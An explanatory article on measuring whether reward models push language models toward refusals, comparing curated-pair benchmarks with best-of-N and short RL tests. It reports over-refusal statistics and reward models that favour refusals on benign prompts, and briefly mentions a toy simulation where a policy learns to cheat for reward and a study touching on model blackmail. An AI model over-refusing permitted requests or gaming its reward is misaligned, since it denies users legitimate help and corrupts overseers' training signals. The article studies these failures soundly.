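# Testing whether a reward model favours refusals: curated response pairs compared with best-of-N selection and short reinforcement learning runs

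## Reward models, refusals and the two kinds of test

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which is higher for responses that are better by the standard it learned in training. Developers use these scores to train language models to give high-scoring responses more often, and sometimes to choose among several drafts when a language model is in use. Flaws in the scores can therefore cause flaws in the language model's behaviour. For example, a language model may start refusing harmless questions if the reward model scores apologetic refusals too highly, or helping with dangerous requests if it scores detailed answers too highly.

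Developers prefer to find such a flaw before a long training run. They can score pairs of responses prepared in advance, or have the language model produce responses and see which score highest.

### How a reward model learns, and what it is for

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. The language model in this last step is called the policy, and the starting policy is the version from just before this step.

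The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Take a prompt asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Suppose response A explains the command and scores 2.0, while response B is a refusal and scores 0.5. The formula turns this gap of 1.5 into a probability of 0.82 that the judge prefers the explanation. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the judge's choice. If the judge chose the explanation, the loss is 0.20 and training widens the gap slightly. If the judge chose the refusal, the loss is 1.70 and training narrows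 the gap, with a correction about four and a half times as strong. If judges choose the refusal often enough, on enough prompts containing the word "kill", the reward model will probably score refusals higher on such prompts in general.

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged, so scores of 102 and 100.5 give the same 0.82. A refusal that scores 0.5 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. Its score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of the other available responses to the same prompt, so the result depends on where those responses come from.

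*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists the main uses of a finished reward model. Best-of-N selection draws several responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Rejection sampling also keeps high-scoring responses, but developers then train on them. In reinforcement learning, the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. The penalty's weight is called beta.

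### Two errors, and the prompts that provoke them

A refusal declines a request and compliance fulfils it. Partial compliance gives general or safe help without the full content that the user asked for. With partial compliance left aside for the moment, there are four cases:

| | The policy complies | The policy refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Benign prompt | Correct | Over-refusal |
| Harmful prompt | Harmful compliance | Correct |

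A model can easily avoid harmful compliance by refusing every prompt, or over-refusal by answering every prompt, but avoiding both is harder. Models seldom refuse ordinary prompts, so researchers have built sets of borderline prompts to test for over-refusal.

The best known is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in their vocabulary, 25 for each of ten types of resemblance. The types include words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, and questions about history. The prompt about killing a Python process is one of the safe prompts, and refusing it is clearly over-refusal. *XSTest* also includes 200 unsafe counterparts made through small edits, such as killing a person instead of a process. Early results showed why both sets are needed. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully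 refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but also 38% of the safe ones. An unmoderated Mistral model fully refused under 1% of the safe prompts, but only 23.5% of the unsafe ones.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the over-refusals to lexical overfitting, presumably because words like "killing" almost always appeared in unsafe contexts during safety training. They could not check this because neither company had published its training data. Their evidence concerns language models, not reward models, but a reward model trained on similar examples could easily overfit in the same way.

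Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) reported in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B already answered nearly all of XSTest's 250 safe prompts properly, and AIMS's *XSTest*, a Stanford catalogue entry that draws on responses from 81 models, marks the set as saturated. If the starting policy answers every safe prompt, XSTest can still reveal a reward model that makes the policy refuse more, but not one that makes it refuse less, because the policy already refuses no safe prompts.

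OR-Bench is the larger and more automated successor. Cui and colleagues had one language model write harmful prompts and rewrite each into five that sound risky but are benign. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 benign prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to detect models that answer everything. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing benign ones was 0.89, so greater safety generally came with more over-refusal.

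The vote can let toxic prompts through. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the rewrites were really toxic, about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote would also be toxic. The share may well be higher in the hard subset, because a prompt enters it only if at least three leading models refused it, and models presumably refuse mislabelled toxic prompts more often than benign ones. Some of the refusals counted as over-refusals in that subset may therefore be correct.

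CoCoNot, which Brahman and colleagues published in 2024, covers more ground. It categorises situations in which a model should not simply comply, including some that have little to do with harm, such as a question too vague to answer. Malik and colleagues took the prompts for their 450 safety items from it and dropped the categories where opinions differ most. One of their examples asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The response labelled correct declines and mentions infection and scarring, while a response with a parts list is labelled harmful compliance. Many people would disagree with those labels. Whether a model should refuse always depends on someone's content policy, so a reward model can fail such an item simply because its developers had a different policy in mind.

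### Responses that are neither one thing nor the other

Some responses are neither clear refusals nor clear compliance, and researchers have classified them differently. Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, however poor the answer, and a response that only offers an alternative as a full refusal. Their "partial refusal", which differs from partial compliance, is any mixture of refusing and complying, for instance a response that calls killing time at the airport unsafe and then suggests ways to do it.

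Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, use five response types: a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance and full compliance. They define partial compliance as general information that is not actionable, given without saying "I can't", and in their user study they class it as a form of refusal. Under the XSTest scheme, the same response would most likely count as full compliance because it attempts an answer. Two teams using these different schemes could therefore report quite different refusal rates for the same policy.

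The method used to count refusals also adds error. For Llama 2 on the safe XSTest prompts, human annotators found 38% full and 21.6% partial refusals. A search for stock phrases such as "I cannot" flagged 48.4% of the same responses, and GPT-4 as a classifier found 30.4% full and 5.6% partial refusals. All three methods ranked the models in the same order, which is reassuring for comparisons between models. A small shift in one policy's refusal rate is harder to trust unless the same classifier counted refusals before and after.

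In Zheng and colleagues' study, 480 participants reacted less than half as badly to partial compliance as to bare refusals. But when the team had five reward models and GPT-4o score all five types of response, partial compliance often came last among the types of refusal, and several models ranked the bare refusal first when the prompt stated a malicious motive. User reactions are a weak guide to safety, since the participants liked full compliance best even when they were playing a malicious user. Still, a reward model can favour bare refusals over partial compliance without favouring refusals over full answers, and a test with only two kinds of response would miss that preference.

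Developers can also build a reward that favours the middle ground on purpose. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the safety training that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Two reward models score each response from 0 to 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and the reward is the product. Some invented figures show the effect on a request that is acceptable in outline but dangerous in detail:

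- full instructions, with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0, earn 0;
- a bare refusal, with helpfulness 0.2 and safety 1, earns 0.2;
- a general overview, with helpfulness 0.6 and safety 1, earns 0.6.

Training on this reward should reduce refusals without increasing harmful compliance. Someone who tracked only refusals might mistake the drop for a loss of safety.

### On-policy and off-policy responses

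A response is on-policy if it is sampled from the policy under study, and off-policy if it comes from anywhere else, such as another language model, a human writer or an old dataset. Lambert notes that this usage is looser than in classical reinforcement learning, where on-policy data must come from the exact current version of the policy. People who train language models also call samples from the starting policy on-policy.

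The looseness hides a real difference, because the policy changes during training. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) study reward models that learned from the starting policy's responses. As the policy changes, its responses become less like those the reward model learned from, and the scores keep rising while human judgments of quality level off or fall. They show that more data of the same kind does not necessarily fix this, because the reward model that best fits the starting policy's responses is generally not the one that best fits the later policy's. Their experiments cover summaries and chatbot answers, not refusals, but the argument is general. It implies that accurate scores on the starting policy's samples guarantee little about the later stages of training.

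Some papers use "off-policy" in a different sense, to describe the reward model itself. Malik and colleagues call a reward model off-policy when its base model differs from the policy's, for example when a reward model built on Llama scores a policy from Tulu, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. (Their table of such cases also includes two Tulu-based reward models, because they learned from a different set of prompts.) The two senses are independent, so a Llama-based reward model that scores a Tulu policy's own samples is off-policy even though the responses are on-policy.

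### Two kinds of test

The first test uses curated pairs. For the prompt about the Python process, somebody prepares two responses in advance, say a short explanation of the command and an apology and refusal to discuss killing, and labels the explanation better. The reward model scores each response separately and passes if the explanation scores higher. The fraction of pairs it passes is its pairwise accuracy. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark of this kind. It includes 250 pairs on XSTest prompts where the answer should score higher and 154 where the refusal should. The test needs no policy and is quick to run. Malik and colleagues say a run of their own benchmark takes about eight minutes for a typical reward model with eight billion parameters.

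The second test starts by sampling the policy many times on the same prompt about the Python process. Perhaps 18 of 20 responses explain the command and two decline. The tester then applies the reward model, either by best-of-N selection or by a short reinforcement learning run, and counts the refusals again. If they go from 10% of responses to 30%, the reward model has moved this policy toward over-refusal on this prompt. This test doesn't require anyone to write a good and a bad response beforehand, but it does require sampling or training, and someone or something must label every response as a refusal or not.

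The two kinds of test can give different results. The explanation in the curated pair may be better than any the policy can write, so it may outscore the apology even though the policy's own explanations do not. Published comparisons of the two approaches help only indirectly, because most of them measure general capability. Malik and colleagues, for example, checked their benchmark against best-of-N selection for 113 reward models, on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual recall, none of which tests refusals. For refusals, the more specific question is which kind of test better shows the direction in which a reward model will move a policy.

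## What it means for a reward model to push a policy toward refusal

A policy's refusal share is the fraction of its responses to a set of prompts that are refusals. The push is the change in this share caused by optimising against the reward model. In the earlier example, refusals rose from 10% of responses to 30%, so the push is +20 percentage points. When a run combines the reward model with other training signals, such as extra example conversations, the push is the refusal share after that run minus the share after the same run without the reward model.

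Testers need to measure the change in refusal share separately for benign and harmful prompts, because opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose a reward model raises the refusal share by ten points on benign prompts and lowers it by ten points on harmful ones. The policy gets worse on both kinds of prompt, but the average change across an equal mix of them is zero.

The formulas below divide responses into refusals and everything else, so partial compliance counts as compliance. They work equally well for any other division, so a developer who uses a reward like OpenAI's safe-completion reward could use them to compute the push toward partial compliance.

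### Preferences, accuracy and existing habits

A reward model can score a refusal above an answer in one pair without pushing the policy toward refusal. For the prompt about killing a Python process, a reward model might give a score of 0 to a command with no explanation, 1 to an apologetic refusal, and 3 to a full explanation. The refusal scores higher than the command alone, but if the policy nearly always writes a full explanation, training will make full explanations more common and refusals rarer.

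Low pairwise accuracy also doesn't show that a reward model pushes a policy toward refusal, because accuracy counts errors without regard to their direction. For example, on a test with 100 benign pairs and 100 harmful pairs, one reward model might get 15 of each wrong, for an accuracy of 85%. Another might get every harmful pair right and 20 benign pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 90%. The second model is more accurate but more likely to cause over-refusal, because all its errors favour refusals.

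Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) shrank the gaps between the scores of the reward model they used as their standard of quality. They kept its ranking, so the modified model was still perfectly accurate. But when they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against it, quality rose more slowly than with several less accurate reward models whose scores were further apart. Their experiment measured general quality, not refusals, but the same reasoning applies. A reward model that scores every refusal very slightly above every answer has an accuracy of zero on benign pairs, yet it would hardly push the policy at ordinary settings.

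A policy's existing tendency to refuse is separate from a reward model's push toward refusal. Llama 2's frequent refusals of safe XSTest prompts are not by themselves evidence about any reward model. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, attribute many safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, the training on example responses that usually comes before reinforcement learning. They analysed traits such as confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived scenario, but not refusals. If refusals can arise the same way, a policy may over-refuse before a reward model has scored any responses, and the reward model's push toward refusal may be zero or even negative.

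### Training with a KL penalty

For training with a KL penalty, one can work out the push exactly. Consider a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives response y, let r(y) be that response's score, and write β for beta, the weight of the penalty. Training searches for the policy π that maximises

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here E_π[r] is the average score of π's responses, and the KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π₀) over those responses. Substituting that definition and collecting terms turns the objective into

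−β · KL(π‖π*) + β · ln Z, where π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1, and it does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best possible policy is π*. This is the starting policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. A larger β brings the multipliers closer together, which makes the optimisation weaker.

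Now let p be the starting policy's refusal share on this prompt. Adding up the new probabilities of all the refusals gives p · E[exp(r/β) | refusal] / Z. The same sum for the compliant responses is (1 − p) · E[exp(r/β) | compliance] / Z. Dividing one by the other removes Z, and taking logarithms gives the change in the log-odds of refusal, where the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)):

change in log-odds = ln E[exp(r/β) | refusal] − ln E[exp(r/β) | compliance]

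Both averages are taken over the starting policy's own responses, so a response that this policy would never write does not affect the push, however high its score. Adding a constant to every score does not change the push either, as with the Bradley-Terry formula. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the pushes of two reward models at the same β can be compared only if their scores are on the same scale. Razin and colleagues rescaled their reward models for a similar reason.

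When β is large compared with the scores, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Each logarithm then reduces to a mean reward divided by β. A small change in the log-odds changes the share itself by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

push ≈ p(1 − p) · (mean reward of refusals − mean reward of compliant responses) / β

Apart from the β, the right-hand side is the covariance between the reward and a variable that equals 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. So under weak optimisation, the direction of the push depends only on whether refusals or other responses have the higher mean reward. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the policy refuses half the time, and the same gap in mean reward then moves the refusal rate about 25 times as far as it would if the policy refused 1% of the time.

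Testers must compute the covariance within each prompt and then average over prompts, because mixing responses to different prompts can produce a false result. For example, a reward model may give low scores to all responses to medical questions, and the policy may refuse those questions more often than others. Refusals would then score lower on average, even if the reward model scored refusals and answers to each prompt the same.

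As β shrinks, the spread of the scores starts to matter as well as their mean. The next term in the approximation to the log-odds change is half the difference between the two groups' reward variances, divided by β². Refusals tend to be formulaic, so their scores probably vary less than those of answers. If so, strong optimisation can favour compliance even where refusals score higher on average, because it shifts probability towards the few highest-scoring answers. That is welcome on benign prompts, but on harmful prompts it could increase compliance under a reward model that seemed safe on average.

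### One reward model and three policies

In the Python example, a refusal scores 1, a bare command scores 0 and a full explanation scores 3. Consider a policy that refuses 20% of the time. When it does answer, it gives a full explanation a tenth of the time and a bare command otherwise. Its answers average 0.3, so a refusal scores 0.7 more than the average answer.

At β = 2, the average of exp(r/β) is exp(0.5) = 1.65 for refusals and 0.9 × exp(0) + 0.1 × exp(1.5) = 1.35 for compliance. The logarithms of these averages differ by 0.20, which raises the log-odds of refusal from −1.39 to −1.19 and the refusal share from 20% to 23.4%, a push of +3.4 percentage points.

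The table repeats the calculation for other values of β and for two more policies. All three policies start with a refusal share of 20% and differ only in their share of full explanations.

| Full explanations among the starting policy's answers | Refusal share at β = 10 | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 64.9% |
| One in ten | 21.1% | 23.4% | 18.9% | 4.3% |
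| Half | 19.0% | 13.1% | 6.1% | 0.9% |

The same reward model more than triples the refusals of a policy that only writes bare commands and nearly eliminates those of a policy that often adds explanations. For the policy in the middle row, the direction of the change depends on β. At about β = 2, full explanations have grown from a tenth of its answers to a third, and its answers average the same score as refusals. Beyond that point, stronger optimisation (a smaller β) lowers the refusal share. The covariance formula correctly predicts a change of +1.1 points for this policy at β = 10, but at β = 0.5 it predicts +22 points when the true change is −16.

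Training would end at these shares if it ran to the optimum, but real runs often stop earlier. How far they get also depends on the scores. Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound grows as the variance in scores among the policy's likely responses shrinks, rising tenfold if the variance falls by a factor of a thousand.

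The response a policy favours can also depend on where it starts and how long it trains. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* simulates a policy that chooses among three actions. Each training step changes an action's logit, the number that determines its probability, in proportion to its current probability and how far its reward exceeds the current average. In one simulation, an honest method solved 80% of tasks and a cheating method always earned the reward. When cheating started out rare, the policy learned the honest method first and switched to cheating only after much more training. In the middle row, refusals could likewise gain early in a run and later lose to full explanations. Simulated runs from the same starting point also sometimes ended in different places by chance. Geodesic cautions that toy models do not prove that language models behave this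 way.

### Price's equation and the selection of traits

Evolutionary biologists have long used an equation for this kind of change. George Price published it in 1970, and *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) gives it in its usual form:

w̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[w · Δz]

Here z is a trait, w is an organism's fitness, and a bar marks an average over the population. The covariance measures selection. If organisms with more of the trait leave more offspring, the trait spreads. The last term covers transmission, meaning any difference between offspring and their parents, such as from mutation.

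The equation fits the derivation above closely. The population is the set of responses that the starting policy gives to a prompt, the trait is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and fitness is exp(r/β). Moving from the starting policy to the optimum makes responses more or less common without altering any of them, so the transmission term is zero. What remains is

push = Cov(exp(r/β), refusal) / E[exp(r/β)]

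which is exact at every β and turns into the earlier covariance formula when β is large. Treating one agent's behaviour as a population is not a new idea. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) applies the covariance term to repeated observations of a single individual, to measure how much reinforcement changes its average behaviour.

The equation cannot carry a forecast forward by itself, because the covariance changes as the population does. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* credits the biologist Richard Lewontin with noticing this, and *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) calls the equation an accounting correspondence and not a law of change. In the middle row of the table, for example, the covariance between reward and refusal is positive at the start, falls to zero at about β = 2 and is negative beyond that. A pattern of reasoning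 therefore increases only while it correlates with high reward, which qualifies the rule of thumb in *Physics of RL* that a pattern correlated with high reward will increase throughout reinforcement learning.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures behind these changes, and tests it on several training pipelines. The authors are mainly concerned with misaligned traits, and they hope measurements will give researchers a shared way to compare and test the qualitative arguments that now dominate the subject. A reward model's push toward refusal is a narrower case of the same problem, in which refusal is the trait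 and the reward model's scores are the source of pressure.

### Whether a reward model can be biased by itself

On this account, the push depends jointly on the reward model, the policy and the optimisation strength. Razin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about general quality, proving that one reward model can be better for training some starting policies while another is better for others. The proof uses two reward models that each give a high score to a different good response, and policies that almost never produce one of the two. In experiments with four public reward models, the one that raised quality most also varied with the starting policy, and it was not always the one with the highest RewardBench score.

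An auditor might reply that a reward model can be biased regardless of the policy it is used to train. If the stated standard is that a correct answer to a benign question should outscore a refusal, a reward model that gives the bare command 0 and the apology 1 violates it. The auditor can show this from those two scores, without a policy or a value of β.

The reply is right about the violation, and the log-odds formula shows what follows from it. Suppose that every compliant response to a benign prompt outscores every refusal. The average of exp(r/β) is then higher for compliance whatever mixture of responses a policy produces, so the optimal policy never refuses more than the starting policy did. Now suppose that a single refusal outscores a single compliant response. A policy that produces only those two would refuse more after training, at every value of β. A violation is thus proof that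 the reward model would push some possible policy toward refusal, and a complete absence of violations proves that it would push none. (The guarantee covers only the optimum. Under Geodesic's update rule, refusals can gain for a while even without violations, because a common but mediocre answer can lose probability quickly and refusals can pick up part of it.)

Almost no reward model could meet so strict a standard, and perhaps none should, because an answer that tells the user to delete the wrong files ought to score below a polite refusal. An auditor can restrict the standard to good answers, but some violations will almost certainly remain. The auditor then has to determine how many there are and how serious they are, which requires choosing which pairs to count.

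For this reason, Razin and colleagues define accuracy only relative to a distribution of response pairs. One of their reward models, trained on preferences between responses from an existing dataset, correctly ranked 76% of pairs from that dataset but only 59% of pairs sampled from the policy. Another, trained on the policy's own samples, correctly ranked 63% of the dataset pairs and 66% of the policy pairs. These figures again concern general quality. They show that the choice of pairs can change which reward model seems better, even when the standard for judging responses stays the same. The violation rate an auditor reports on curated pairs therefore depends on the choices of whoever wrote them instead of on the policy.

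## Scoring curated response pairs

### From prompts to accuracy

A test on curated pairs starts with a content policy that defines which prompts a language model should refuse. The tester then collects harmful prompts and benign ones that resemble them, as in XSTest.

Each prompt needs an answer and a refusal. The tester can write both by hand, or sample several language models and sort their responses. Sampling often fails to produce the worse response, because modern models rarely refuse benign prompts or comply with harmful ones. In that case, the tester can change the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) to make the model over-cautious or reckless. People should also check that the answers to benign prompts are correct.

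The reward model then scores both responses. Random guessing would pick the better one half the time. Because accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the two scores are, testers can compare reward models whose scores are on different scales.

Finally, the tester computes pairwise accuracy separately for benign and harmful prompts. A reward model with 80% accuracy on benign pairs and 95% on harmful pairs has the same average, 87.5%, as one with 95% on benign pairs and 80% on harmful pairs, but most of the first model's errors favour refusals and most of the second's favour compliance.

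Small test sets also limit precision. If a reward model's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy on 250 pairs will fall within about four points of that figure 95% of the time. A difference of two or three points between reward models on one subset is therefore weak evidence that one is more accurate.

### RewardBench's safety section

RewardBench dates from 2024, and newer reward models have overtaken the ones it first ranked, but its safety section still illustrates the method well. It contains 740 pairs in five subsets:

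| Subset | Pairs | Response that should score higher |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals Dangerous | 100 | Refusal |
| Refusals Offensive | 100 | Refusal |
| XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | Refusal |
| Do Not Answer | 136 | Refusal |
| XSTest Should Respond | 250 | Answer |

The dangerous and offensive requests came from a dataset that the Allen Institute for AI was still developing, and the other prompts came from published test sets.

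Lambert and colleagues sorted reward models into three groups: those that handled both kinds of prompt well, those that tended to favour refusals even on benign prompts, and those that tended to favour compliance even on harmful ones. UltraRM-13b favoured compliance, with an accuracy of only 18.0% on the dangerous requests but 94.8% on XSTest Should Respond. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat favoured refusals, with accuracies of 93.0% and 41.6% respectively, which means it scored the refusal above the answer for 58% of the safe XSTest prompts.

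The table below gives results for these two and three others. The column for all harmful prompts combines the four refusal subsets, weighted by size.

| Reward model | Dangerous requests | All 490 harmful prompts | XSTest Should Respond | Published safety average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 84.0% | 84.7% | 93.6% | 88.2% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | 82.0% | 81.4% | 90.4% | 83.9% |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 93.0% | 89.0% | 56.8% | 82.6% |
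| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93.0% | 86.3% | 41.6% | 76.3% |
| UltraRM-13b | 18.0% | 39.2% | 94.8% | 54.3% |

A reward model's safety average may not show which way it errs. The averages for Tulu-2-DPO-70B and StableLM-2-12B-Chat are only 1.3 points apart, but StableLM scored the refusal higher on 43% of the safe XSTest prompts, while Tulu did so on under 10%. Scores on the harmful prompts alone would be even more misleading, because Qwen1.5-14B-Chat does slightly better on them than Starling-RM-34B, the best all-round model in the table.

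The averages also appear to contain a weighting error. Lambert and colleagues say that they weighted each subset by its number of prompts, but for all eight reward models in their summary of safety results, the published average matches the subset results only if the two XSTest subsets swap sizes, which gives the benign pairs a weight of 154 instead of 250. With the listed sizes, the average for Qwen1.5-14B-Chat falls from 76.3% to 71.2%, and UltraRM-13b's rises from 54.3% to 58.0%. Even with the correct weights, two thirds of the prompts are harmful, so a reward model that always scored refusals above answers would get 66%, and one that always scored answers higher would get 34%.

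A low score does not necessarily mean the developers made a mistake. Lambert and colleagues describe UltraRM-13b as focused on helpfulness, without a strong notion of safety. They add that some developers rely on a separate classifier to block harmful outputs after the language model has written them, and that the safety section may be an unfair test of reward models meant for such a system. Preference data can also affect the score. Two Zephyr chat models that differed only in how their developers had filtered the data scored 74.3% and 61.0% on safety, and Lambert and colleagues attribute the gap to the removal of refusals.

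A mismatched reference model could have distorted the Qwen scores. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A tester can still get a score from such a model by comparing how probable a response is under the trained model and under a reference model, usually the version from before DPO. Qwen's developers did not say clearly which reference model they had used. In a separate experiment, Lambert and colleagues found that using the wrong one could reduce accuracy to about the level of chance, although Qwen's 93.0% on dangerous requests is far from that level.

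### RewardBench 2 and its disputed labels

Malik and colleagues changed the safety items in RewardBench 2 from two responses to four. Each of the 450 items has one noncompliant response, which is the correct choice, and three compliant ones. The reward model gets an item right only if it scores the noncompliant response above all three others, which is harder than ranking a pair. Random guessing gets 25%.

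The team sampled responses to CoCoNot prompts from 12 language models. GPT-4o judged whether each response complied, using a separate rubric for each type of request. Some of these rubrics allow partial refusals, so the correct response isn't always a flat refusal. Most recent models declined as CoCoNot recommends, so compliant responses were scarce. To get more of them, the team included intentionally unsafe models such as dolphin-2.0-mistral-7b and used altered system prompts to make other models comply. The team checked every item by hand.

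Malik and colleagues describe the safety domain as a test of whether reward models can correctly comply or refuse, but they also report that the noncompliant response is the correct one in every item. Because no item rewards answering a benign prompt, a reward model that scored refusals above answers to every question would get 100%. The safety score therefore measures resistance to harmful compliance but doesn't detect over-refusal, even when it is severe.

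Recent reward models do very well on the safety test. The 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list score between 88.1% and 96.9%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest overall score, gets 96.7% on safety, or about 15 errors in 450 items. General-purpose language models acting as judges do somewhat worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 88.1% and Claude Opus 4 gets 89.5%, though Malik and colleagues note that the providers' safety filters may have blocked some requests, which could have lowered these scores.

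With so few errors, disputed labels can decide which reward model ranks first. In the tattoo-gun item, for example, the answer labelled as better is a refusal. One reason to decline is that a homemade machine can spread infections, possibly to people other than the builder. But the parts are ordinary, adults can legally get tattoos in most places, and someone who goes ahead without advice may skip sterilisation altogether. A developer who finds the second argument stronger would call the labelled answer an over-refusal, and would see the item as rewarding the behaviour that a test of over-refusal should catch.

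A tester with a different content policy could relabel such items. If that policy favours answering, the tattoo-gun item has three correct responses and one wrong one, so it no longer fits the four-way format but can easily be split into three pairs. The tester could then report accuracy under both sets of labels. If the ranking of reward models changes, the change reflects the difference in policy and gives little evidence about which model recognises harm better. RewardBench's Do Not Answer subset may have a similar problem. Starling-RM-34B ranked the refusal higher for 97.4% of the XSTest prompts that call for one, but for only 61.8% of the Do Not Answer prompts. It's impossible to tell from the score alone whether the reward model missed real harm or the labels are debatable.

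The lack of benign prompts also makes some of the results hard to interpret. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two preference datasets, one from the Tulu project and one from Skywork, a Chinese developer of reward models. For each of five small base models, training on the Skywork data gave a safety score 5 to 9 points higher than training on the Tulu data. The Skywork-trained models may detect harm better, or they may give all refusals higher scores.

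A benchmark with benign prompts can help separate these explanations. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used 157 benign prompts from XSTest and 284 harmful ones from the same sources as RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an earlier reward model from Skywork, scored 93.3% on RewardBench 2's safety items. On RM-Bench pairs with matching styles, it got 93.4% of benign pairs and 98.8% of harmful pairs right. A general preference for refusals therefore probably does not explain this model's high safety score, and it may not explain the benefit of Skywork's data either.

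### What else differs within a pair

An answer and a refusal may differ in length and formatting as well as compliance, come from different language models, or contain signs of how someone produced them. A reward model can get a pair right or wrong because of any of these differences.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of style. They prepared every answer and every refusal in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. They compared each version of the better response with each version of the worse one, making nine comparisons per prompt. The results below are for four of their reward models on benign prompts, where the answer should win. A response counts as more elaborate if it is detailed and the other is short, or if it has Markdown and the other does not.

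| Reward model | Answer more elaborate | Same style | Refusal more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4% | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 96.8% | 92.8% | 57.5% |
| Tulu-v2.5-DPO-13B (Nectar data) | 98.3% | 90.5% | 33.1% |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 40.1% | 38.2% | 37.2% |

The Tulu model favours elaborate text rather than refusals. When both responses have the same style, it scores the answer higher nine times out of ten. The StableLM model scores refusals higher in about six pairs out of ten whatever the style, which fits its poor result on RewardBench's benign prompts and suggests that it favours refusals themselves. The last column alone doesn't show this difference, because both models appear to strongly favour refusals there.

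A reward model's preference for elaborate text can also make it score harmful answers above refusals. The Tulu model got 84.5% of harmful pairs right when the styles matched, but only 39.4% when the harmful answer was more elaborate than the refusal. A policy's refusals are usually shorter and plainer than its answers, so the mismatched pairs are probably closer to what the reward model would score in training. Matching the styles therefore isolates the preference for refusals better, but gives a less realistic estimate of how training would push the policy towards or away from refusing.

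SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, another DPO model, seems instead to prefer shorter and plainer text. It got 94.1% of benign pairs right when the refusal was more elaborate, but only 66.7% when the answer was more elaborate. Lambert and colleagues tried to keep length from helping reward models on RewardBench by making the better response similar in length to the worse one or shorter. This removes an advantage for models that favour long responses, but gives one to models like SOLAR.

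Different authorship is harder to avoid, because few language models will write both a refusal and a harmful answer to the same prompt. For benign prompts, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write both responses, using an over-cautious system prompt for the refusal. For harmful prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusals, but a much smaller model without safety training, Llama-3.1-8B-Lexi-Uncensored-V2, wrote the harmful answers. A reward model could score well on the harmful pairs just by preferring GPT-4o's writing. This may partly explain why reward models are often more accurate on RM-Bench's harmful prompts than on its benign ones.

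Artificial responses can also be too easy to recognise. For RewardBench 2's factuality items, Malik and colleagues compared mistakes models made naturally with mistakes they were instructed to make in a system prompt. The natural mistakes were harder for reward models to detect. The team did not report this comparison for its safety items, but some of the compliant responses there also came from altered system prompts. One of the tattoo-gun responses calls the project "exciting and fun", a tone that might lower its score whatever instructions follow.

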